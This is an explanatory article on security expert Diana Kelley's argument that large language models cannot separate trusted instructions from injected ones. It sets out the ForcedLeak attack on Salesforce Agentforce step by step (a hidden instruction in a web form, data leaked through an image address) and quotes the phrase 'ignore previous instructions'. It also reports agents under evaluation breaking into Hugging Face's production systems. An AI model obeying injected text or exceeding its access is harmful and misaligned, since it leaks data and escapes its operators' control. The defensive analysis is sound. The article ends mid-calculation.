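# Diana Kelley on prompt injection and the security risks of large language models

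## Who Diana Kelley is and what she has said about language models

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer (CISO) of the AI security company Noma Security, says that a large language model cannot reliably distinguish its operators' instructions from those an attacker has slipped into its input. She therefore thinks companies should build protection into the software and permissions around the model and stop expecting the model to protect itself.

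Kelley has made this case in conference talks, interviews, courses and short articles. She comments as an experienced practitioner and reports no experiments of her own. She makes the case most fully in *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing*, an interview of 6 April 2026 on Alice's podcast *Curiouser & Curiouser*.

### Career and commercial interests

Kelley has worked in IT and security for almost four decades and traces her interest in AI to IBM Security. IBM had built Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and her team began training a version called Watson for Cyber Security to work as an analyst in a security operations centre, which monitors a company's systems for attacks. Ambiguous words were a problem. She told Alice that a person who hears "salting the hash" knows from the conversation whether the subject is breakfast or cryptography (where it means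 adding random data to a password before scrambling it), but that this was very hard to teach Watson. Transformers, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use, eased the problem by letting a model use much more of the surrounding text. This history is relevant to her later argument because helpful context and attacks reach the model by the same route.

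After IBM, Kelley was cybersecurity chief technology officer at Microsoft and then CISO at Protect AI, a Seattle start-up. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a much larger security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. Kelley chose to stay with start-ups, which she expects to do the most about the security risks of AI. She was CISO at Noma by 4 August, the date of Newsworthy's *Noma Security Strengthens Leadership Team with Key Appointments* (2025).

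Both firms sell protection for AI systems. Protect AI (2025) described its product range as AI scanning, security for language models and red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Noma's products identify the AI a company has, rank the risks, test the systems with attacks and protect them while they run, according to the company description that CIO Influence printed under an undated interview with Kelley. Noma Security calls itself an "agent security and governance platform" in its 28 October press release, *Noma Named to Fourth Annual Fortune Cyber 60 List* (2026). Evolution Equity Partners invested in both firms. Noma raised $100 million around the time Kelley joined, according to CIO Influence.

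This matters because her conclusion is also her employer's sales argument. A company that believed its model could resist malicious text would have less reason to buy a product that monitors the model from outside. Niv Braun, Noma's chief executive, argues for such a product in TechNadu's *AI Observability*. He says that monitoring a running AI system means watching every prompt, response and tool call in real time, and that defenders need "a different observability layer entirely" to do it. Digital IT News' *Noma Security Adds Proven Leaders to Executive Team* quotes Braun praising Kelley's reputation as "one of the most-trusted voices in AI security" when she joined, so Noma probably hired her partly for her public speaking. Her hosts sometimes have a commercial interest too. Alice also sells AI security, and its interviewer, Mo Sadek, mostly agreed with her.

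Kelley's commercial interest does not make her wrong. It is more of a reason to question her remedies than her diagnosis, because people with nothing to sell can check how a model handles its input.

### The basic terms, in an assistant that reads email

Suppose a company gives its sales staff an assistant for incoming email. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An employee types a request to summarise the morning's messages and draft replies.

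As Kelley points out on the podcast, the employee is typing into ordinary software, which sends the model that request along with the earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and the emails themselves. The software also adds the system prompt, the developer's own instructions, which the employee normally never sees. Here they might include an order never to send customer records outside the company. All the text that the model receives for one response makes up its context window. Amit Chita of Mend.io, another security vendor, also gives much the same list in Security Boulevard's *The Prompt Injection Peril* (2026).

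If a message asks about refunds, the software can search the company's files and paste the relevant pages into the context window before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the software also lets the model choose and carry out actions, such as sending the reply or changing a database entry, the assistant is an agent.

Prompt injection is text that makes the model act against the intentions of those who deployed it. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the chat box. Protect AI, following Simon Willison, the developer who named the attack, describes prompt injection as linking a malicious prompt to an innocuous one. The malicious part may be as simple as an instruction to ignore whatever came before.

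In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read later, without needing access to the chat box. With an email assistant, anyone who knows the email address can do this. Kelley gives a hypothetical example in TechNadu's *Three Controls To Curb Shadow AI*, an undated interview from her time at Noma. A message looks routine but contains the hidden words "delete the customer database". The assistant treats them as a valid command, and it deletes the records if the employee who received the message has production-level privileges, meaning the power to change live systems. The deletion depends on those privileges as much as on the model, since an assistant that can only draft text cannot delete anything.

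Another example from the same interview fits the definition less well. In it, an attacker edits a company's stored mission statement to read "BigPharma is committed to making all of our customers sick", and a model then copies the line into a press release. The false sentence contains no instruction, and many security specialists would call this data poisoning. On the Alice podcast, Kelley herself distinguishes "context poisoning", which lasts, from indirect prompt injection, which she describes as more ephemeral.

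Kelley also often uses the terms "guardrail" and "trust boundary" in her talks. A guardrail is a measure meant to stop unwanted model behaviour. It may be inside the model, such as training or a ban in the system prompt, or outside it, such as a filter on incoming mail or a limit on what the assistant may delete. A trust boundary separates input that a system may treat as commands from input that it must not. In the email assistant, it should separate the developer's instructions from the stranger's message, but Kelley complains that the context window erases this boundary.

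### The OWASP list

Security teams often sort these risks by the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The list builds on OWASP's best-known one, which covers web application risks and is more than 20 years old, according to Splunk's *LLM Security*. Volunteers and company staff write the LLM list within OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which has released several versions, including one labelled 2025. The project has more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*. Alice's *Curiouser & Curiouser* identifies Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam as the project's founder and co-chair.

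Vendors have ties to the project. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* mentions the company's gold sponsorship, and Protect AI walked through the list in a webinar, *Securing LLM Applications*, that also demonstrated its testing product, Recon, and runtime product, Layer. Kelley herself is a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's effort to score the severity of AI vulnerabilities. The list reflects a broader judgement than any one company's, but it still comes from within her industry.

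### From the supply chain to the injected instruction

Before prompt injection became central to her work, Kelley covered attacks on machine learning in general, including backdoors, model theft and physical objects built to fool a classifier, in the 2022 edition of her LinkedIn Learning course *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Security Risk*. The course also covered failures that need no attacker, such as reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the intended task.

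At Protect AI her main subject became MLSecOps, the practice of building security into each stage of machine learning development. She taught it in a second LinkedIn course, *Introduction to MLSecOps*, in April 2024, and in a free four-part video programme that insideHPC's *Protect AI Democratizes AI Security Training* (2024) announced in September. In a 24 May interview with Silicon Republic, *The role of cybersecurity in AI system development* (2024), Kelley warned that attackers were already hiding malicious operators in models and exploiting the AI supply chain. She also talked about language models in these years, on an undated episode of the We Hack Purple Podcast, where she and the host, Tanya Janca, discussed the OWASP list, models that had taken in bad code, and users who broke software licences without knowing it.

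Kelley stated her earlier position most clearly in *Why LLMs Are Just the Tip of the AI Security Iceberg*, an article for the security news site Dark Reading that Protect AI republished on 28 August 2024. She writes that LLMs deserve the attention they get because they can invent facts and expose private data, but that they are only one visible part of a much larger attack surface. An AI system incorporates open source components, development tools, data sources and often models that somebody else trained, and an attacker can plant malicious code in any of the tools or models before the company receives them. Most organisations have no inventory of these parts, so they cannot check them. Kelley feared an AI counterpart to SolarWinds and MOVEit, two attacks that each compromised a widely used software product and exposed many of its customers.

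Her remedy was a security programme with five measures:

1. Set policies for security, bias and fairness across the whole AI development stack, with tools that enforce them.
2. Scan tools, models and code libraries for vulnerabilities, and fix what the scans find.
3. Keep an AI bill of materials, an inventory of every tool, library, pre-trained model and code dependency in a system.
4. Use free, open source security tools made for AI.
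5. Encourage collaboration and openness, for instance through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

The reasoning comes from ordinary software, where attacks through suppliers are well documented. But the article gives no incidents or figures for AI, and the catastrophe it describes is a forecast. Its advice, especially on scanning, also matches what Protect AI sold. It mentions prompt injection once, under the fourth measure, as something that free scanning tools "can detect and protect against".

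Her other posts for the company covered similar subjects. Protect AI's *Posts by Diana Kelley* lists eight between January 2024 and June 2025, and the company filed only the iceberg article under "LLM Security". The last, dated 23 June 2025, was about threats in "AI runtime", the stage at which a finished system is in use.

By April 2025 Kelley had begun to speak about agents. On 28 April, at the RSAC Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco, her session "Principles of GenAI Security: Foundations for Building Security In" covered the attack surface of generative AI and how established security principles have to change for it. According to the programme, the session would give practical guidance on securing agents, managing risk and designing secure architectures. The same day she sat on a panel about shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval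 or knowledge, and the agenda again included the bill of materials. Also that day, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its agreement to buy her employer. On 12 May she was the guest on Google's Cloud Security Podcast. The questions in *EP224 Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025) still concerned MLSecOps, model testing and the origin of training data.

The change is plain after her move to Noma. In the TechNadu interview she names indirect prompt injection as the most overlooked way for a malformed prompt to do harm. An undated talk on agents, which Kelley, in *Agentic AI*, pitched to security teams, starts from a comparison with an intern: nobody should hand an agent the credentials, payment data and production access that they would refuse a trainee. (The conference organiser HumanX also listed her as a speaker for September 2026.)

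On 21 April 2026, Kelley gave a keynote entirely about indirect prompt injection on the second day of an AI summit run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Its title, "Cram it Up Your Cramhole, LaFleur", comes from a line in the film *Dodgeball*, and "cram hole" is Kelley's nickname for the context window. In the abstract, she calls indirect prompt injection "a structural reality of how large language models operate", not just another vulnerability to patch. She tells designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the blast radius, the most damage that can follow when one part of a system is compromised.

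That position is quite different from the one behind the free scanning tools of 2024, but the two are compatible, because a scanner outside the model can catch some injections even if no scanner catches them all. In between, Kelley moved from a company whose business included scanning models and their supply chain to one that guards running agents, and the systems moved from answering questions to taking actions. Her public record does not show how much each change contributed to the difference. Rob T. Lee, the SANS Institute's chief AI officer, introduced her before the summit as someone tracking the second change, which he thought most security teams had yet to absorb. On the Alice podcast, she still worried about the supply chain, including the AI that suppliers embed in their products and staff who install connections to outside tools before the security team knows of them.

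## Why she says prompt injection cannot be fixed inside the model

Kelley begins her argument with what happens after a user presses Enter. She explained this slowly on the Alice podcast because she thinks most people imagine that their prompt goes to the model alone.

### The "cram hole"

The email assistant's software joins the employee's request, the system prompt, the earlier turns, the tool definitions and any documents it has fetched into one text. Kelley says the documents can run to hundreds of pages or a whole company drive. The software splits the text into tokens and passes them to the model, which uses the entire sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. The software appends a token and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

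Kelley's nickname for the context window refers to that joining. In her example, the developer writes a rule against obeying the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and the attacker writes a line telling the model to ignore the system prompt and listen to the attacker. Both reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. If enough of the text supports the attacker's instruction, she says, it can outweigh the rule. Many users have seen a harmless version of this when a long chat drifts off course and they give up and start a new one. The chat drifts because its earlier turns keep influencing the model's predictions.

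Security engineers have spent decades separating the control plane, which carries trusted instructions about what a system may do, from the data plane, which carries whatever users put in. Kelley argues that an LLM "flattens" the trust boundary between them. The abstract that SANS published for her April keynote describes system instructions, user inputs, retrieved content and tool outputs blending into a single token stream, in which the model does not distinguish trust levels or privilege boundaries. A guardrail written into the system prompt is therefore more text in that stream, competing with the text it is supposed to control. She concludes that creating reliable guardrails inside the LLM is "basically impossible".

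Kelley's account leaves out that developers of chat models label each part of the text with its role, such as system, user or tool. But these labels are tokens too, and nothing in the model's arithmetic stops a sentence labelled as tool output from steering the answer as strongly as the system prompt does. Whether it does so depends on what the model learned in training. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, the processor blocks a forbidden operation however the program is written. Kelley is right that nothing enforces the boundary in a language model, but researchers have to measure how well a trained model keeps to it anyway.

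### A thousand failures, then a success

Kelley's other argument is about testing. She told Alice that a red team can send the same malicious prompt a thousand times and see the guardrails hold every time, and then on the thousand-and-first attempt the same prompt, "or a slight variation", gets past them. An identical prompt can later succeed because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so one unlikely token early in an answer can change everything after it.

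A little arithmetic shows how much a thousand clean results prove. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that the tests have not ruled out at the usual 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

So the red team can rule out a success rate of 1%, but not a rate of 0.3%, or about 30 successes in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 230 tries. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the team would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success.

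This calculation applies only to repeats of one prompt, or to random draws from a fixed pool of prompts. Real attackers try a new wording when one fails. Each wording has its own success rate, and a thousand trials of the old one are almost no help in estimating it. Randomness is therefore the less important half of Kelley's argument. If the software always picked the most likely token, another copy of a prompt that had failed a thousand times would almost certainly fail again. A slight variation might still work, because nobody can test every possible wording.

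Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models by attacking them. One strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, ten attempts raised the figure to 33.6%, and a hundred raised it to 63%. Independent attempts would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The gap is probably because some targets gave way quickly while others resisted nearly everything. A company would want to know which kind of target its own assistant is, and an average success rate doesn't show that.

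### The comparison with SQL injection

Kelley contrasts prompt injection with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and a visitor's browser runs it. She says a website is deterministic, so a company can test it before release and, if it has tested and fixed the flaw properly, guarantee that the flaw is gone. She gives testing too much credit, because tests can miss a flaw in a website too. Any guarantee comes from the way engineers build the fix.

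*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* is a stronger source for the comparison. David C published it in December 2025, four months before the podcast. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body with no security product to sell. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form asks for a surname and the program pastes the answer into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it, which can expose or change the records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the surname, and the database engine treats whatever arrives in the slot as data, even if it looks like a command.

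That cure works because a database handles commands and data differently, and engineers can enforce the difference. David C writes that in an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling it to approve them for interview. The model may follow that instruction because it has no separate input for text it should only read. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

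David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot fully repair an LLM, because it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training it to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, only adds that distinction on top. He still considers such measures useful, and notes Microsoft's finding that marking the data sections makes injection harder.

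This supports Kelley better than her own comparison does. She says the industry still struggles with SQL injection, but according to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. If he is right, the comparison is worse for language models, because prompt injection has no equivalent of the known cure that developers were slow to adopt for SQL injection. His hedge is still appropriate, because he is arguing from how the models are designed, and the lack of a built-in distinction does not show how good a learned one can become.

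### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers have been trying to teach models that distinction for years. In 2024 OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the system prompt above the user's messages and both above text from tools or web pages. They split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions and placed these at different levels. Because these instructions did not conflict, they trained the model to respond as it should to the whole request. When a lower instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if the lower one were absent. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including some unlike those in its training.

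OpenAI later trained GPT-5 Mini on a harder set of such conflicts, called IH-Challenge. On an internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions, the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Its score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose by about as much, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. The training also lowered a measure of how much people or graders prefer the model's answers, from 0.46 to 0.40, while scores in science and mathematics held steady.

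These results are hard to reconcile with Kelley's statement that the LLM "doesn't know what's a system instruction versus what isn't", because a model with no trace of the distinction could hardly score 0.95 on a test of it. But nobody can inspect the behaviour a model learns in training and prove that it will hold for every input, as an engineer can for a parameterised query. The results therefore refute the strong version of her claim, that the model cannot distinguish instructions from other text in its context window, but not the weaker version, that nobody can guarantee which instructions it will follow.

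### How often attacks succeed now

AI companies now report injection tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both include a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and with model developers. Its attacks come from public competitions and are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks by trial and error.

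| Model and task | Design of the test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: coding, tools, computer use | 1,804 fixed attacks, 37 scenarios | 0.1% on one attempt; 1.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra: coding, tools, computer use | 1,810 fixed attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra: indirect injection | OpenAI's own automated attacker | 0.21% | OpenAI |
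| Fable 5.1: computer use | Shade, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1: web browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1: coding | Stronger version of Shade, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | Anthropic |

The Anthropic rows show results without the company's special injection filters. The Gray Swan rows are not a fair comparison of the two companies, because the attack sets differ slightly and OpenAI tested a version with safeguards on.

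Models have improved a great deal. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time. On OpenAI's test of indirect injection, failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers had broken Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. That is 11 of 14 scenarios, and if Anthropic used the same design in September, the comparable result for Fable 5.1 is 2 of 14. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists results for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, that are similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, although the company also found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

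Progress is uneven across the industry, however. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with competitors' on the Gray Swan benchmark, shortly before Astra's release, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best competing model and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. A company that chooses its model on price may get one of the more vulnerable ones.

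A good score against fixed attacks can also go out of date without any change in the model. According to The Decoder's report on the launch of Opus 5, attackers succeeded against the model within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, the same model's figure is 4.8%. By then Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios, and had begun to count answers from a backup model. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the newer attacks probably account for part of the rise.

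The last row of the table shows the problem more clearly. VentureBeat reported in February that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded. By September, the stronger Shade attacker was succeeding in 90.93% of its coding attempts against the newer Opus 5. Anthropic also cites research from 2025 in which attackers bypassed published defences by adapting to them.

The 56.87% figure for Fable 5.1 is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. First, Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and a criminal attacking an unknown company's assistant would rarely have that advantage. Second, every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's system uses as a backup when a filter suspects hacking. The system passed about 64% of requests to this backup. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself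 and followed the injected instruction in none of them. The same calculation as before puts its true rate below about 0.1%, but only against this attacker and only for requests that the filter let through. Customers depend on the whole system, however, and the attacker succeeded against it more than half the time until Anthropic switched on further filters outside the model, which cut the success rate to 12.80%.

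The evidence therefore supports the claim that defenses inside the model are not reliable, but not the claim that they are not improving. Whether an attack success rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much damage one success does. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1%, that would compromise one assistant on average, which may be tolerable if the assistant can only write summaries, but not if it can pay invoices. Kelley's keynote abstract calls embedded guardrails "insufficient" when a company relies on them alone. That description fits these numbers better than "basically impossible" does, unless "reliable" means something close to never failing. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in a solution, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

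### Whether the model is only a prediction machine

Throughout the podcast Kelley calls the LLM a prediction machine, a file of numbers that takes in tokens and predicts more tokens. She uses this description to argue against claims that these systems are sentient. When an agent wrote an aggrieved post after a software project rejected its code, she took the post as a good prediction of what an irritated developer would write. She also uses the description to argue that the model cannot work out security for itself, and that executives who think it is clever enough to do so have misunderstood what they bought.

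This is an accurate account of how the model produces text, but a poor guide to what the model can do or will notice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. A system that can do this can also work out that a stranger's email has no authority to order the deletion of a database.

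Kelley's argument does not depend on the premise. It requires that trusted and untrusted text arrive by the same channel, and that nobody can verify in advance how the reader will treat every possible message. Both conditions hold even for a model that reasons brilliantly. Such a model is like a capable clerk who receives the manager's orders and strangers' letters in one pile, all unsigned and typed on the same paper. The clerk understands every word and will catch most forgeries, but a good enough forgery will sometimes work because the clerk has only the content to go on. Kelley goes wrong only when she treats the premise as a limit on how good the model's judgement can get, and the test results since 2024 are evidence against such a limit.

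More capable models also aren't automatically more resistant to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 5 is smaller than Opus 5, but it was Anthropic's most robust model against the stronger Shade attacker in coding. With extended reasoning on, the attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5. The backup model may explain part of that gap, but the attacker also beat Opus 5 directly.

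## How an injected instruction becomes a data leak or a harmful action

A model that follows an injected instruction only produces text. Harm occurs when software or a person acts on that text. Kelley's main example is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product that Sasi Levi and colleagues at Noma discovered in 2025.

### ForcedLeak, link by link

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and leads (potential customers). Agentforce lets a company build agents that work with those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on the company's public website and saves each submission as a new lead. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

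The attacker writes instructions in the form's description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is far more than a sales enquiry needs. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks the agent about that lead. The agent then fetches the record, and the instructions enter the context window along with the employee's question.

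Noma's text, which Willison reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, looked like a list of questions. One question was about mixing colours, and another was a request for the leads' email addresses. In the last item, Noma told the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

An image in a chat reply arrives as a web address, and the employee's browser contacts that address to fetch the picture without the employee clicking on anything. The request includes the whole address, so if the model has added stolen data to the end, whoever runs the server can read it in the server's log.

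Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material, should have blocked requests to any other server. But the registration of one domain on the list had lapsed. Noma's researchers registered it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, and the browser then treated their server as trusted.

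Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. By 8 September Salesforce was enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its Agentforce and Einstein AI products, and Noma published the details on 25 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that Salesforce also re-secured the expired domain. The flaw's severity score later rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. That score puts it in the "critical" band, but it rates how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it showed that the theft was possible but not how often criminals succeed at it.

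Most of the steps match entries in OWASP's list:

| Step in ForcedLeak | OWASP category |
|---|---|
| A stranger's form entry gives the agent instructions | Prompt injection (indirect) |
| The agent collects the email addresses of other leads | Excessive agency, arguably |
| The chat window loads an image from an address the model wrote | Improper output handling |
| The email addresses reach an outsider's server | Sensitive information disclosure |
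| The trusted list includes a lapsed domain | None: an ordinary configuration error |

The 2026 edition of the list describes almost the same attack. A column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), quotes the list's entry on "trusted-surface indirect injection", in which an attacker plants text in a feedback form, support ticket or similar channel. The model then uses its user's privileges to do things the attacker could not do directly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP has also widened its improper output handling category to cover programs that automatically fetch whatever the model's output links to.

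Excessive agency is the least certain label. Sales staff may well want an agent that can compare all their leads, so broad access could be part of its job. But a question about one lead did not require everybody else's email address, and a sales agent has little reason to accept questions about colours. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) quotes a description of the flaw that lists "overly permissive AI model behavior" as one of three weaknesses, along with poor validation of context and the gap in the content security policy.

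### Whether old neglect made the theft possible

On the Alice podcast, Kelley told this story to make a point about "hygiene", the routine maintenance that security teams struggle to get money for. She said the injection "would have worked regardless", but the data got out only because nobody had kept the list of trusted sites up to date. She expects agents, and attackers who use AI, to expose many more such lapses.

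She is right about the route Noma used. If Salesforce had renewed the domain or deleted it from the list, the browser would have refused to load the image, and the email addresses would not have leaked. This also supports her larger argument, because a control outside the model would have stopped the theft even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

But the attack needed more than the lapsed domain. An attacker who owned it would still have had to get an image into an employee's Salesforce page, which the agent made possible. If the agent had ignored the form entry, or had been unable to look up other leads, the $5 domain would have been of very little use. Kelley singles out the last step of the attack because it is the most familiar to security teams and the cheapest to fix. Those are good reasons to start there, but they don't make it the cause.

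The data could also have leaked without the image. A content security policy of this kind restricts what a browser loads by itself, but it doesn't stop a person from clicking a link. An attacker could have used the injected text to request a link with the data in its address, and an employee might have clicked it. An agent with permission to send email could have sent the data without the browser. Salesforce seems to have thought the problem went beyond one domain, since it also restricted the addresses that its AI products could use.

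Salesforce had neglected the faulty list, so a customer with perfect maintenance would have been just as vulnerable. Kelley uses ForcedLeak to support a general claim that many organisations have not done their basic maintenance, but for customers it is better evidence for her other worry, about AI built into suppliers' products.

Her account is still more measured than the one her company gave the press. Levi told The Hacker News that agents present a "fundamentally different and expanded attack surface". Willison, who has no stake in Noma, called ForcedLeak a "classic" case of what he calls the lethal trifecta: a system that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. Security researchers already knew about the attack's last step, stealing data through image addresses. Kelley agrees with Willison that this step was old, and with Levi that agents will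 make such steps matter more.

### Harmful actions, with and without an attacker

A destructive action can take fewer steps than a data leak because no data has to leave the company. In Kelley's hypothetical example, an email contains an instruction for an assistant to delete the customer database. Injection and excessive agency are enough for this attack to work, and a list of trusted websites would not help prevent it.

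OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) illustrates them with a tool that summarises email, which only needs to read one person's messages. The tool has an unnecessary function if it can also send messages, excessive permissions if it can send them as any user, and excessive autonomy if it sends them without asking. Kelley's imagined assistant has all three faults. It manages email but can also delete databases, which it has no obvious need to do. It uses the full privileges of an employee who can change live systems, and nobody has to confirm a deletion.

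Kelley's example of an altered mission statement is also hypothetical, and it is closer to data poisoning than to injection. The harm comes when public relations staff assume the text is accurate and publish it, whatever permissions the model has. OWASP would probably classify the result as misinformation, its term for false output that people or programs rely on.

Kelley told TechNadu that a malformed prompt is like a misplaced comma in a legal contract, where one simple error could cost thousands in unnecessary refunds. She did not explain how the refunds would happen. A developer might word a refund rule ambiguously in the system prompt of an agent that can pay customers by itself. That would be an accident, whereas the indirect prompt injection she goes on to discuss is an attack. A filter for malicious text would miss the accident because the prompt would contain no malicious text. A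 limit on how much the agent can refund would reduce the damage in both cases.

An incident in July 2026 had no attacker either. According to Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found and shared a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Cross presents this as a supply chain risk. It is also excessive agency, because an evaluation does not normally require access to another company's production systems.

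Three months earlier, on the Alice podcast, Kelley had said that agents "have a goal and they'll hit it however they can", and that in doing so they expose serious lapses in maintenance. The Hugging Face break-in supports her point about persistence. It fits her point about maintenance less well, because a company can patch every known flaw and still have a zero-day that nobody has reported. Limits on what an agent can reach therefore matter even when systems are well maintained.

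### What Kelley has said about the OWASP list

Kelley recommends OWASP's resources and discussed the LLM list with Tanya Janca on the We Hack Purple Podcast, but no entry-by-entry commentary by her on any edition has been found. She does not mention the list in the Alice and TechNadu interviews, and the announcement of Protect AI's webinar about it names no speaker. A comparison of her views with the list therefore has to start from what she says about each risk, not from a ranking of her own.

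The table sets her main statements beside the ranks in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions, which Citadelo lists side by side.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Kelley's treatment of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Her main subject since she joined Noma |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The theft in ForcedLeak |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The deleted database; her comparison of agents with interns |
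| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Her main subject at Protect AI |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | The mission statement; advice on checking training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | Absent from the Alice and TechNadu interviews |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Warnings about people who trust a model's wrong answers |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Leaked internal system names as a sign of attack |
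| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind RAG) | Unexpected search results as a sign of a compromised datastore |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The image in ForcedLeak, though she blames the lapsed domain |

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

OWASP published the new edition in early August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes on which risks matter most. This time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team had built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders kept the incident share low so that one noisy year of data could not override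 the experts.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

A rough calculation shows how much the final rank depends on the method. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks with the published weights. Injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would score

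0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

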